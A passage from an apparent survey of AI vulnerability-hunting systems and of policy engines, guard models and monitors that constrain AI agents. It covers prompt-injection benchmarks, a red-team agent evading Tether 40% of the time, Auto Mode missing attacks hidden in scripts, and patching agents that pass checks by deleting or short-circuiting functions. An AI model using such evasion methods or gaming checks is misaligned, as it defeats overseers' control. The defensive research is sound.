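2. It examines each new code change against the repository and the threat model. When a customer first connects a repository, it also scans the project's history.
3. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox.
4. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, which Aardvark scans.
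5. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to apply it.

In March 2026 the product became Codex Security, a research preview for ChatGPT customers, who can edit the threat model. When they correct a severity rating, the agent uses the correction in later scans.

The third step is less strict than the equivalent in RoboDuck or FuzzingBrain. OpenAI says Codex Security tests findings in a sandbox "where possible", so customers may receive some that no program has confirmed. This is hard to avoid for some flaws. OpenAI's published examples include a service that keeps the same session after a user changes their password, and a database client that does not verify the server it connects to. Neither mistake makes a program crash, so a fuzzer with ordinary sanitizers would miss both. A model can detect them because it can compare what the code does with what it is meant to do.

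This ability may be the strongest reason to let the model lead, but ready-made checks don't cover the problems it lets the model find. A sanitizer has a built-in definition of a memory error, but before a program can detect a session that should have ended, someone has to write down when sessions should end.

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. It did not name the repositories, state how many flaws they contained or give the number of false alarms. The beta figures from March have similar gaps. Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI presents the rarity of critical findings, in under 0.1% of changes, as a sign that the system produces little noise, but a scanner that missed most critical flaws would also report few of them.

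OpenAI does not say what share of those 11,353 findings proved correct. It reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during the beta and that exaggerated severity ratings fell by more than 90%, but it does not give the starting figures. A halving could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. The open-source results are easier to check because fourteen of the flaws that Codex Security found in those projects are listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

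By June 2026 the system had scanned over 30 million changes in more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that an automatic process had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The system is widely used, but the announcement doesn't give the total number of findings or explain how the automatic process judged them. The automatic count might include flagged lines that disappeared in unrelated rewrites.

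Outsiders can still test the product only in limited ways. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI published the code of its command-line tool in July, but that only approved customers could use the scanner behind it.

OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, the maker of Buttercup. Security researchers in the programme use Codex Security on open-source projects, then validate the findings and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 506 of the programme's 2,118 reports, about 24%, according to the survey *SoK*. Because experts had already filtered the reports, this figure reflects their work as well as the agent's.

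### A strong model with a one-paragraph instruction

In 2026 Anthropic went further and removed most of the workflow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Researchers placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started the coding agent Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test for them, adding debugging code when needed. It then either stated that it had found nothing or reported a flaw with steps for reproducing it.

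Two pieces of structure remained. A model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and each agent then focused on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. At the end, another copy of Mythos Preview judged whether each reported bug was real and important enough to pursue. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

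The searches concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can verify them reliably. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real. So a model can search with almost complete freedom and still produce accurate reports, if a program can confirm the kind of flaw it reports.

Results across a wider range of software were good but more mixed. By May 2026, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were valid and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had estimated.

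Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company had withheld the details behind these numbers and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. VulnCheck, a security vendor, noted that Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also pointed to curl, where one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported was real, three were false, and one was a bug with no security consequences.

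Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and a shortage of patches does not mean the reports were wrong. Within 90 days, maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an older automated system that finds kernel bugs by fuzzing. By contrast, Google's Big Sleep had sent out just 87 reports by October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them.

### Do better models make fixed workflows obsolete?

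Supporters of model-led design argue that a fixed workflow preserves its engineers' view of what models could not do at the time. Buttercup's small steps, for example, suited models that had little access to tools and rarely wrote an input that crashed the program. Models soon overcame both limits. The survey *SoK* found that in early 2024 models mostly carried out steps people had specified, and that by October 2025 agents could find, prove and patch flaws in real software without human intervention. Engineers who had fixed every step in 2024 would have had to redesign their system to benefit fully from this progress. Anthropic, by contrast, used the same simple set-up for Mythos Preview as for its earlier searches, which is close to the improvement without extra work that Theori had hoped for.

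But model-led systems also become outdated. RoboDuck scanned whole codebases with single questions because agents seemed impractical at that scale, and less than a year later Anthropic was assigning an agent to each promising file. Theori had also written most of its patching agent by hand in mid-2024, before general coding agents could do the same job. Anthropic's set-up shares two of RoboDuck's ideas. Both use a ranking that takes little compute before the work that takes more, and both test the result by running the program. The case against fixed workflows is therefore persuasive for search instructions but much weaker for the final test, because even if a better model makes fewer false claims, a maintainer still needs a way to identify them.

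Defenders of the conventional pipeline reply that a free search generates too many wrong proposals, and they can cite two systems in the final. FuzzingBrain lost 13.5 points to the accuracy multiplier, nearly as many as RoboDuck, while no other system lost more than 1.1, and most of the patches the two submitted were wrong. These losses are good evidence against submitting patches without adequate checks, but weak evidence on whether a model should choose where to look. *SoK* found that FuzzingBrain's invalid patches, like RoboDuck's, came in bursts on one or two challenges, and FuzzingBrain's patch tests had failed. On the Java flaws, the two systems earned more for proofs of vulnerability than any other finalist.

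False reports have also become less of a problem with the best systems. The curl maintainer who found most AI-written reports invalid in 2025 described many high-quality ones in 2026. Filtering still seems to matter, because maintainers have limited time even for correct reports. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, but only 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. The survey *SoK*, which compiled these figures, cautions that reports sent by different routes also differ in severity, age and validity, so the review may not explain the whole difference.

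## The case for running many methods side by side

Team Atlanta, which won the AIxCC final, ran fuzzers and language models together. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Their system, Atlantis, looks for flaws with several search systems at once, sends each confirmed flaw to several patching agents, and keeps whatever passes a common set of checks. *SoK*, the study of the contest, calls the design "ensemble-first", meaning that any technique that contributes something of its own is worth including.

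A team can't easily tell in advance which fuzzer will suit a program or which agent will understand a flaw, but it can quickly check whether an input crashes the program by replaying it. It can therefore run many methods and needs only one to succeed. The others use computing time, but the check keeps their failures from reaching a maintainer as false reports. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *ATLANTIS*, their team's technical report, that no single patching agent did best on every task.

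Another argument for running many methods is reliability. Some projects will not compile with a certain compiler or setting, and others generate part of their code during the build, which defeats some analysis tools. A system with only one method stops at the first such obstacle. The report compares Atlantis to N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that one team's mistake does not make the whole system fail.

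### Three search systems and a shared pool of inputs

For each challenge, Atlantis builds the program, sets a budget and starts two search systems. One, Atlantis-Multilang, runs on every program. The other is Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the program's language.

Atlantis-C runs three general fuzzers, LibAFL, AFL++ and libFuzzer, because they respond differently to the same harness. It also runs a directed fuzzer, which favours inputs that bring the program closer to a chosen point in the code. Atlantis-Java concentrates on sinks, the calls where hostile input could do damage, such as those that open a file or run a command. It combines a directed version of Jazzer with symbolic execution and agents that write inputs. Atlantis-Multilang has six ways of generating inputs and relies more on models.

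In one of the simpler model-led methods, a model reads the harness and writes a Python function that generates test inputs. Atlantis runs 20 samples, records which parts of the program they reached and returns that record to the model, which improves the function. The team set this loop to four rounds. Models are poor at the byte arithmetic that some harnesses require, so the team wrote a library that packs the values correctly and reports an error when the model specifies something impossible.

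Each method can build on seeds that the others produce. Once a model has written a file with a valid header, for example, a fuzzer can alter it many thousands of times to explore the code that runs after the header check, and symbolic execution can calculate a value that the fuzzer keeps missing. In Atlantis-C, a component called the ensembler collects inputs from all the generators, removes those that add nothing and distributes the rest.

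Every crashing input goes through the same verifier, which replays it in a copy of the organisers' environment. On a delta scan, the input must also not crash the old version of the program. The surviving logs of the final contain 1,003 proofs of vulnerability, of which 118 passed verification. On C programs, Atlantis-Multilang supplied 76 of these and Atlantis-C 18. On Java programs, the specialised system supplied 15 and Atlantis-Multilang 8. One proof could not be traced. Atlantis-C also produced 68 duplicates, so it would probably have supplied more than 18 verified proofs if it had run alone.

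These figures support running more than one search system, but some techniques contributed very little. In *OSS-CRS*, a later project that includes several Team Atlanta members, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that Atlantis's symbolic execution component contributed 1.7% of the system's results. Notes on each type of Java flaw made a much larger difference. Claude 4 wrote a working input in 36 of 110 trials with an early version of the notes, and in 95 with the final version.

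Atlantis was also expensive. It spent $103,300 on computing and models, about 29% of the seven finalists' total spending. That comes to $263 per point, well above Buttercup and RoboDuck. Unlike those two, however, Atlantis kept running to the end.

### Eight patching agents and one set of tests

Atlantis-Patching, the part of Atlantis that repairs flaws, has eight agents. Team Atlanta wrote six and took the other two, Aider and SWE-agent, from public coding projects. The team deliberately made its own agents different from one another. Martian locates the fault, then edits one function at a time. Vincent works out which properties the program should preserve before it writes anything. Another agent uses a model that the team trained to choose which code to read.

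The search for a repair ends when one patch passes the coordinating program's checks. The program recompiles the code, replays the proof of vulnerability, and confirms that the patch changes only source files and leaves the harness unchanged. The agents' instructions contain the same rules, but the program tests every patch because an agent may not follow them.

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, describe this patching system in more detail and test it separately under the name PatchIsland. They found that if the system had accepted the first patch to pass, some agents would have won too often because they were fast only by deleting a function or making it return early. Such a patch stops the crash and can pass the tests if a project has few of them.

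PatchIsland therefore runs only four workers in parallel, and each tries its agents one after another, starting with those that most often produced correct patches during development. Where possible, agents running at the same time use models from different companies, so that one company's rate limit does not hold up all of them. The agent with the highest priority solved 91% of the cases that PatchIsland solved, so the others served mainly as backups.

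The researchers also measured how much the variety added. They ran five of the agents five times each on 92 planted flaws from the contest. A repair counted as successful if it stopped the crash and passed the functional tests.

| Agent | Flaws repaired in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|
| ClaudeLike | 72 |
| Martian | 76 |
| Vincent | 83 |
| MultiRetrieval | 84 |
| Prism | 84 |
| Any of the five | 87 |

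If the agents failed independently of one another, the chance that all five would miss a given flaw would be

20/92 × 16/92 × 9/92 × 8/92 × 8/92 ≈ 0.00003

and the expected number of flaws that nobody repaired would be far below one. In fact there were five. The agents mostly fail on the same hard cases, as one would expect of systems that use similar models and tools, and the variety added only three repairs to the best single agent's total.

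PatchIsland itself repaired 84 of the 92. Kim and colleagues also tested the patching parts of Buttercup and RoboDuck. One repaired 57 and the other 16, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. The comparison is also rough because the researchers had to separate both patchers from the systems they were built for.

The stronger result is that PatchIsland broke down on none of the flaws, whereas its two rivals broke down on 21.7% and 8.7% of them, for example because a build failed. During the final, Martian failed when a code-navigation server did not start, and MultiRetrieval at one point hit a rate limit, but other agents produced the patches. They could not make up for a failure of the coordinator, which all the agents depended on. A broken file link in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, stopped the coordinator from starting on that project, and three flaws went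 unrepaired.

PatchIsland submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organisers accepted 31, more than for any other team. Of its 28 patches for planted flaws, 27 were correct, but only 4 of the other 14 were. One of those four repaired a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and matched the fix that the maintainers later merged except for one blank line. The researchers blame the lower success rate on a lack of functional tests written for flaws that weren't planted. One incorrect patch only caught the error that a data parser raised and returned nothing. Running more agents can't correct a weakness in a test they all share, and it may give a wrong patch more chances to pass.

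### Using patches to find duplicates

Several search systems running at once will find the same flaw many times. Comparing stack traces removes some of the duplicates, but one flaw can crash a program in different places, and separate flaws can crash it in the same place. Atlantis first compares stack traces and applies some rules for particular types of flaw. Like Buttercup, it then tests the crashes against its patches and treats those that one patch stops as the same flaw.

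PatchIsland applies this test twice. When a new crash arrives, the system replays it against every existing patch and drops the crash if any patch stops it. When a new patch arrives, the system replays the crashes still waiting in the queue, then checks whether the new patch also handles everything an older patch was written for. If it does, the system merges the two into one report. In the final, this identified 65 of 122 proofs as duplicates.

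The method assumes that a patch removes only one cause. A patch that disables a whole feature would stop every crash in that feature and make separate flaws look like one. A correct patch can do the same. In the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, a parser read too far when parsing the words "true", "false" or "null". The organisers had planted these as three flaws. PatchIsland had a crashing input for only one of them, but its patch corrected all three.

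Because a duplicate patch counted against a team's accuracy, four finalists also tried to submit as few patches as possible while still stopping every known crash. Suppose patch A stops crashes 1 and 2. Crash 3 then appears, and patch B stops all three. B alone would be enough, but a system that submitted A immediately now has two overlapping patches.

*SoK* reports that the four systems handled this differently. Atlantis acted on each new proof and considered only crashes that no patch yet covered, which was simple and fast but could leave it with A and B. Buttercup recalculated the whole set each time, which gives a better set but risks submitting a replacement for a patch already sent. BugBuster ran its calculation every hour. Artiphishell also recalculated everything but held each patch for at least an hour, giving up some of the points for speed to make a better choice.

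### Artiphishell's 53 components

Artiphishell, built by the largely academic team Shellphish, took the idea of combining methods further than Atlantis did. It had 53 components, and the team built its own platform to start them when needed and pass data between them. Models wrote grammars that described valid inputs, and added notes to the program that signalled when a fuzzer had reached an interesting state. A weighted vote among several tools and models identified the functions most likely to contain flaws.

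Artiphishell had two patchers. One was an agent that explored the code freely, while the other used conventional analysis to collect the relevant code and then asked a model for a patch in a single step. Atlantis stopped at the first patch that passed, but Artiphishell gathered all the candidates and ranked them. It also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to see whether it would still crash. All the patches it submitted were correct, but it did not submit many.

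Shellphish's system finished fifth, with about a third of Atlantis's score. *SoK* concludes that Shellphish over-engineered it at the expense of reliability, so that it missed flaws that basic techniques can find. It also estimates that a system that only applied those techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. This is a serious objection to crediting Atlantis's win to its variety, since much of Atlantis's lead came from staying available while others failed.

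Both systems combined many methods, so variety alone does not explain why one finished first and the other fifth. A more likely explanation is how much their parts depended on one another. Atlantis's search systems could each find and report a flaw without the others, whereas each added component that must exchange data with the rest is another place where the whole system can fail. However, the final included only one example of each design, and Artiphishell lost some points because of a configuration error.

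### MDASH: auditors, debaters and provers

Several members of Team Atlanta later joined Microsoft, where they worked on MDASH, a system for finding flaws in the company's own code. *Defense at AI speed*, Microsoft's May 2026 announcement of the system, describes more than 100 specialised agents running on a mixture of models. The most capable models do the hardest reasoning, and cheaper ones handle the steps with many queries. Only the last of the system's five stages tests findings by running a program.

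| Stage | What happens | What a finding is judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The system indexes the code and maps where an attacker could supply input | Nothing yet |
| Scan | Auditor agents propose flaws and give evidence | One model's judgement |
| Validate | Debater agents argue for and against each finding | Models' judgement of other models |
| Dedupe | The system merges findings that describe the same flaw | Similarity, for example whether one patch covers both |
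| Prove | Prover agents build an input and run the program | What the program does |

Microsoft treats disagreement between models as information, so a flaw reported by an auditor becomes more credible if a debater running on a different model can't refute it. This is a better safeguard than asking the same model twice, but it isn't a deterministic check, and the models may share an error. The prove stage adds a deterministic check, but only "where the bug class admits it", which excludes flaws that cause no recognisable failure.

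The order of the stages also matters. Atlantis replays every crashing input, regardless of what produced it. MDASH has a panel of models debate each finding before testing it, presumably because building a proof takes far more work than reading a claim. If the panel rejects a true finding, it is never tested.

Microsoft reported four sets of results in May:

- Its researchers used MDASH to find 16 flaws in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical ones that could let an attacker run code remotely.
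- On an unpublished sample driver that the company uses in job interviews, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and reported no false ones.
- On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 past flaws in one and all seven in the other.
- On CyberGym, the benchmark of 1,507 real flaws to reproduce, it scored 88.45%, about five points above the next entry at the time.

The Windows flaws are the most convincing of these, because they were new and Microsoft had to fix them. The driver test rules out memorised answers but consists of one run on one program. The test on past flaws is harder to interpret. Microsoft built its agents by studying earlier vulnerabilities and their patches, and if those included any of the 35 test cases, the scores are too high. People who knew the component's file format also wrote an add-on to build the log files needed to trigger a flaw, and the 96% depended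 on it.

CyberGym gives the agent a description of each flaw, so it tests reproducing flaws more than discovering them. MDASH scored four points higher than Claude Code's 84.5%, a small lead for a system with over 100 agents, although the two used different models.

### Newer results for MDASH

By June the score had risen to 96.5%. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* explains that this figure counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one in the task, so part of the rise may come from a looser scoring rule. The company kept the same models and rebuilt the system around them, mainly improving how the system chose which code to examine and traced calls between functions. June's Windows update fixed ten more flaws that MDASH had found.

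The most useful part of the June report is its account of the 52 tasks that MDASH still failed:

- In 8, the auditors did not find the flaw.
- In 10, the auditors found it and the debaters wrongly rejected it.
- In 34, the provers could not build a working input.

So MDASH lost more correct answers in the debate than in the search. In one of the ten cases, the auditor correctly reported that the program could use memory after releasing it. But it described this only as a "risk" if some cleanup code released the memory, and the debaters found no path where that would happen. A newer model, GPT-5.5, named the exact line, which gave the debaters something to verify. Microsoft does not report how many false findings the debaters correctly removed, so nobody can tell whether the stage is worth its ten errors.

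Proof was the largest obstacle by far. Many of the programs needed complex files, such as fonts or video, and some took too long to build. Microsoft plans to connect MDASH to OSS-Fuzz to use its ready-made builds and seed collections, which would bring this model-led system closer to the conventional pipeline. Newer models also helped, solving between 19 and 23 of the 52 failures in three trials.

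In July Microsoft added MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model trained for security work, to MDASH. *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), from the trade publication CBINEWS, reports that the model handles up to 90% of MDASH's queries and GPT-5.4 handles the rest. The pair scored 95.95% at about half the cost of other leading commercial models. The competing systems Microsoft listed scored between 83.2% and 85.6%, but the gap is only meaningful if all of them were scored by the same rule. If the result holds, most of the work in such a system does not need the strongest model.

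Microsoft has since widened MDASH's use. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that selected US agencies and partners could try it. In October, Kim (2026) described in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* how the company's FORGE Lab was extending its research from Windows to the Linux kernel.

### Atlantis on ordinary projects

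All seven finalists published their code, but more than six months later hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. Chin and colleagues found the same obstacles in all seven systems. Every team had built its own version of the same supporting services, such as one for tracking model costs. The systems were written for the contest's cloud, which no longer exists, and Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. No one could combine a fuzzer from one system with a patcher from another without rewriting one of them.

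OSS-CRS is a framework that runs such systems side by side on a single machine, against any project prepared for OSS-Fuzz. Each system works in its own container with a fixed share of processors, memory and model spending. The systems exchange seeds, proofs and patches only through a shared folder, so if one crashes, the others can continue with what it has already shared.

So far the team has moved only part of one finalist, Atlantis's three search systems. Each took between one and about four person-days to adapt. The researchers left out symbolic execution and Atlantis-C's backup fuzzers, then ran the rest on eight open-source projects, giving each project 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 of model use. They found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, and the other six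 were awaiting a response.

Some of the eight projects had been fuzzed heavily for years, so ten new bugs for at most $400 of model use is a good return. The result also shows that Atlantis can find flaws without its full range of methods or a contest-sized budget. The researchers did not report what an ordinary fuzzer would have found on the same projects in the same time. OSS-CRS can already run systems from different teams together, but Chin and colleagues have not yet measured whether a combination finds more than its best member does alone.

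## The case for fixing the permitted actions in advance

If a model writes a bad patch, tests on a copy of the program can catch it before it affects anyone. But disconnecting a server from a live network immediately affects everyone who depends on that server, so any limits on the agent have to be in place beforehand.

The best argument for enforcing those limits outside the model is that they contain the damage from a wrong judgement even if nobody foresaw the mistake. If every action has to pass through the policy engine, and disconnecting the payroll server needs a person's approval, the model can't disconnect it alone, whether it has misread a log, invented an alert or obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in an email. People can read such rules, test them before an incident and find out afterwards which one allowed an action. The rules also stay in force when a company changes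 models, whereas the effect of instructions in a prompt depends on how well each model follows them.

### Google's two layers

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, combine permission rules with defences that are themselves models. A policy engine checks each action the agent requests before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Its rules can depend on the action's risk, the context and the agent's recent actions. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. In another, an agent that has just processed data from a suspicious source needs the user's approval to email outsiders.

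The second layer uses models in three ways. Developers train the main model on examples of prompt injection to ignore planted instructions. Smaller "guard models" check the agent's inputs and outputs for signs of attack. A model can also estimate how likely a plan is to end badly, and a high estimate can trigger stricter rules.

Díaz and colleagues think neither fixed rules nor model-based defences are enough alone. Writing rules for everything an agent might do is hard, and gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. Rules also contain little context. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing what the user wanted or stealing the document, and a simple rule cannot easily distinguish the two. A model has a better chance of doing so, but new attacks can fool it and its failures are hard to predict. They therefore consider model-based defences inadequate on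 their own for critical or irreversible actions, which would include many responses to an intrusion.

Díaz and Olive (2025) argue for this design without reporting test results, and in their abstract they call it an "aspirational framework". Researchers have since built and tested several similar systems.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Putting the policy in the agent's instructions is simpler than fixing the permitted actions in advance, but the model may not follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this approach on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The agent ran on a small open model with the policy in its instructions. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of its changes to bookings and other records broke a clause that the researchers could check automatically, most often because it acted without first getting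 the customer's confirmation. The figure falls to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several announced changes.

NOMOS, the system they built, converts the policy into rules once, before the agent starts work:

1. Conventional code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model drafts rules for the clauses, choosing each condition from a fixed vocabulary. It does this five times.
3. Conventional code checks whether each draft can work with the available tools, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A rule survives only if it appears in most of the five drafts.
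4. NOMOS saves the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

Each rule names some tools and a condition. A "forbidden" rule blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks them until it holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition blocks the action but a forbidden rule allows it. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for clauses about approval.

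The policy engine takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has approved a refund. When the engine blocks an action, it returns the rule and the policy sentence to the agent, which can then ask for the missing approval or try something else.

With the engine in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither difference in success rate was statistically significant.

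Yu and colleagues also tried using a model as the verifier. It read the whole conversation before approving or refusing each change. Task success was about the same, but the simulations took 74% longer, and the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations. NOMOS needed no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. When they replaced the verifier with a model that could run on their own machines, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16%, against 32% for NOMOS. That drop would matter to a defender who cannot send network data to an outside company.

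### Giving the rules more context

NOMOS is fast because its rules check only the tool, its arguments and a few recorded facts. Its results on AgentDojo show that these limited checks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes much more in some kinds of work than in others. This benchmark gives an agent office, banking and travel tasks and plants malicious instructions in the material it reads. In the banking tasks, NOMOS reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, it reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the completion rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Legitimate Slack tasks often required the agent to use names and links it had found by reading, which the rules could not distinguish from those supplied by an attacker.

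*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy engine more context by converting each proposed action into a set of records, each with a fixed list of possible values. Conventional code fills in the simple records, such as whether a tool deletes data. A language model fills in others by reading the surrounding text. For example, it might classify an email address as supplied by the user, taken from a trusted file or found in untrusted text. Conventional code then applies three groups of rules to the records. The first limits the agent to the tools its task needs, the second prohibits certain actions in every task, and the third sets conditions, such as a person's approval, for uncertain cases.

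A model also drafts these rules, using tool descriptions, examples of harmless tasks and attacks that got past earlier drafts. Z3, a logic solver, then checks the draft. It searches for a set of record values r and a decision v such that

Rules(r, v) and not Safe(r, v)

The Z3 solver searches for a decision that the rules would produce but that a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it proves that none exists, an administrator reviews the rules before the system starts using them. The rules then stay fixed while the agent works.

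Because each record has a limited set of values, the proof covers every situation the records can describe, but it does not show that the records are correct. If the model classifies an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the policy engine will apply the correct rule to a false fact. ActGov therefore still depends on a model's judgement, though only for narrow questions with a few possible answers.

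The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which legitimate tasks also require the agent to follow instructions from third parties. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Benchmark | Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% |
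| AgentDyn | None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 0.7% | 60.0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov prevented about eight successful attacks per hundred attempts and lost about 17 completed tasks per hundred. It was still far more usable than CaMeL, an earlier and stricter design, which stopped every attack in the same test but completed no tasks. Whether ActGov is worth using depends on how much harm a successful attack and an unfinished task would each do. An unfinished task is usually a nuisance for an office assistant, but it might leave an intruder on the network when an agent is responding to an intrusion.

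### Judging a command by its effects

NOMOS and ActGov both rely on tools whose names and arguments show what they do. But an agent with access to a command line can run a script that reads, copies and uploads files in a single step, and the command itself may show none of this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the command first and then decides whether to keep its effects.

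Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged. It records the command's requests to the operating system, while a proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. From this record it infers a sequence of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against its rules. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

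Tether also labels files by how sensitive they are and updates the labels as data moves. In the paper's example, an agent may read a confidential list of servers and may upload a harmless status report:

1. The agent uploads the report, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the server list into the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the first command exactly, and Tether blocks the upload.

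A fixed list of permitted commands would have treated the first and third steps alike. Tether tracks the label through any number of intermediate files the agent uses. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether cautiously treats data as having moved between them, even if none did.

The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For the 24 rules used in the tests, the researchers proved seven guarantees, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs cover action sequences of any length but assume that Tether has inferred the actions correctly. An agent told to get around an early version succeeded 40% of the time because of gaps in the tracing. After two rounds of fixes, its success rate was zero.

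In their main test, Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, the part of Claude Code in which a model reviews commands before they run. They replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. In some runs, the agent had a harmful side task as well as its ordinary work.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
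|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change between trials. Given Tether's rules, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether but sometimes allowed connections the rules prohibited.

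The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excluded runs with background processes or database queries. The researchers had also refined the rules using traces from the benchmarks, so the false alarm rate might be higher on unfamiliar work. Even a 4.7% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were harmful, about 98% of the runs that Tether blocked would be harmless.

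Tether partly restores defenders' ability to test an action before it takes effect, as they can with a patch. It can hold back a request to disconnect a server, but it cannot show how the disconnection would affect the server's users, because those effects occur on other machines.

### Permission rules in cyber defence

These benchmarks test whether an agent obeys a refund policy or leaks a file while doing ordinary work. They do not cover incident response, where an intruder is moving through a network and the agent must weigh the harm of the attack against the harm of stopping it. Two systems from 2026 do apply fixed limits to cyber defence, but their tests provide much less evidence of how well the limits work.

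Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, describe a system that finds and repairs security problems in vehicle software. Suppose a program in a car passes outside input straight to a command shell, which would let an attacker run commands. CyberLLM would handle it as follows:

1. A fixed pattern flags the line. A language model explains the finding and looks for flaws that the patterns missed.
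2. A decision agent chooses no response or a soft, moderate or hard one. Records of similar incidents can raise this level but not lower it.
3. A fixed playbook supplies the main repair steps for that type of flaw. A model may add others, and its instructions tell it to prefer steps that gather evidence or confirm the repair.
4. A guard checks each step before it runs. Suppose one step relies on information from an unauthenticated source. The guard refuses it.
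5. CyberLLM passes the refusal back to the decision agent, raises the response by at least one level and makes a new plan, which the guard also checks.
6. If the plan passes, CyberLLM applies the repair and stores a signed record of the outcome.

The guard makes four fixed checks. The objective must be on a permitted list, and the type of action must suit that objective. Every input the action is based on must come from an authenticated source, and the action may write only to trusted destinations. A separate model also judges whether the action serves the objective. It cannot approve an action that failed the fixed checks, but it can refuse one that passed them, so a mistake by this model could block a useful repair.

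The fifth step is harder to defend. Petrovic and colleagues describe as conservative a policy that only ever escalates. That is accurate if the main danger is doing too little, but in a moving car a stronger response may be more dangerous than a weaker one. A refusal because of an untrusted source is also a reason to doubt the evidence, and doubtful evidence hardly justifies a stronger response.

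The published results measure only detection, so they do not show whether fixing the permitted actions in advance prevents unsafe ones. On nine vehicle modules containing 47 planted flaws, the fixed patterns found 34% of the flaws, and adding the model raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on two clean files. The paper concludes that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but it reports no test of the guard.

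Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, measured the effect of applying fixed limits to a language model's plans. Their system, ASPO, protects gateways, the small computers that connect devices such as sensors and cameras to a wider network. It can choose from ten security measures, including blocking listed addresses, dividing the network into segments and permitting only outbound connections. These measures can form only 1,024 combinations, so engineers could in principle examine every one in advance.

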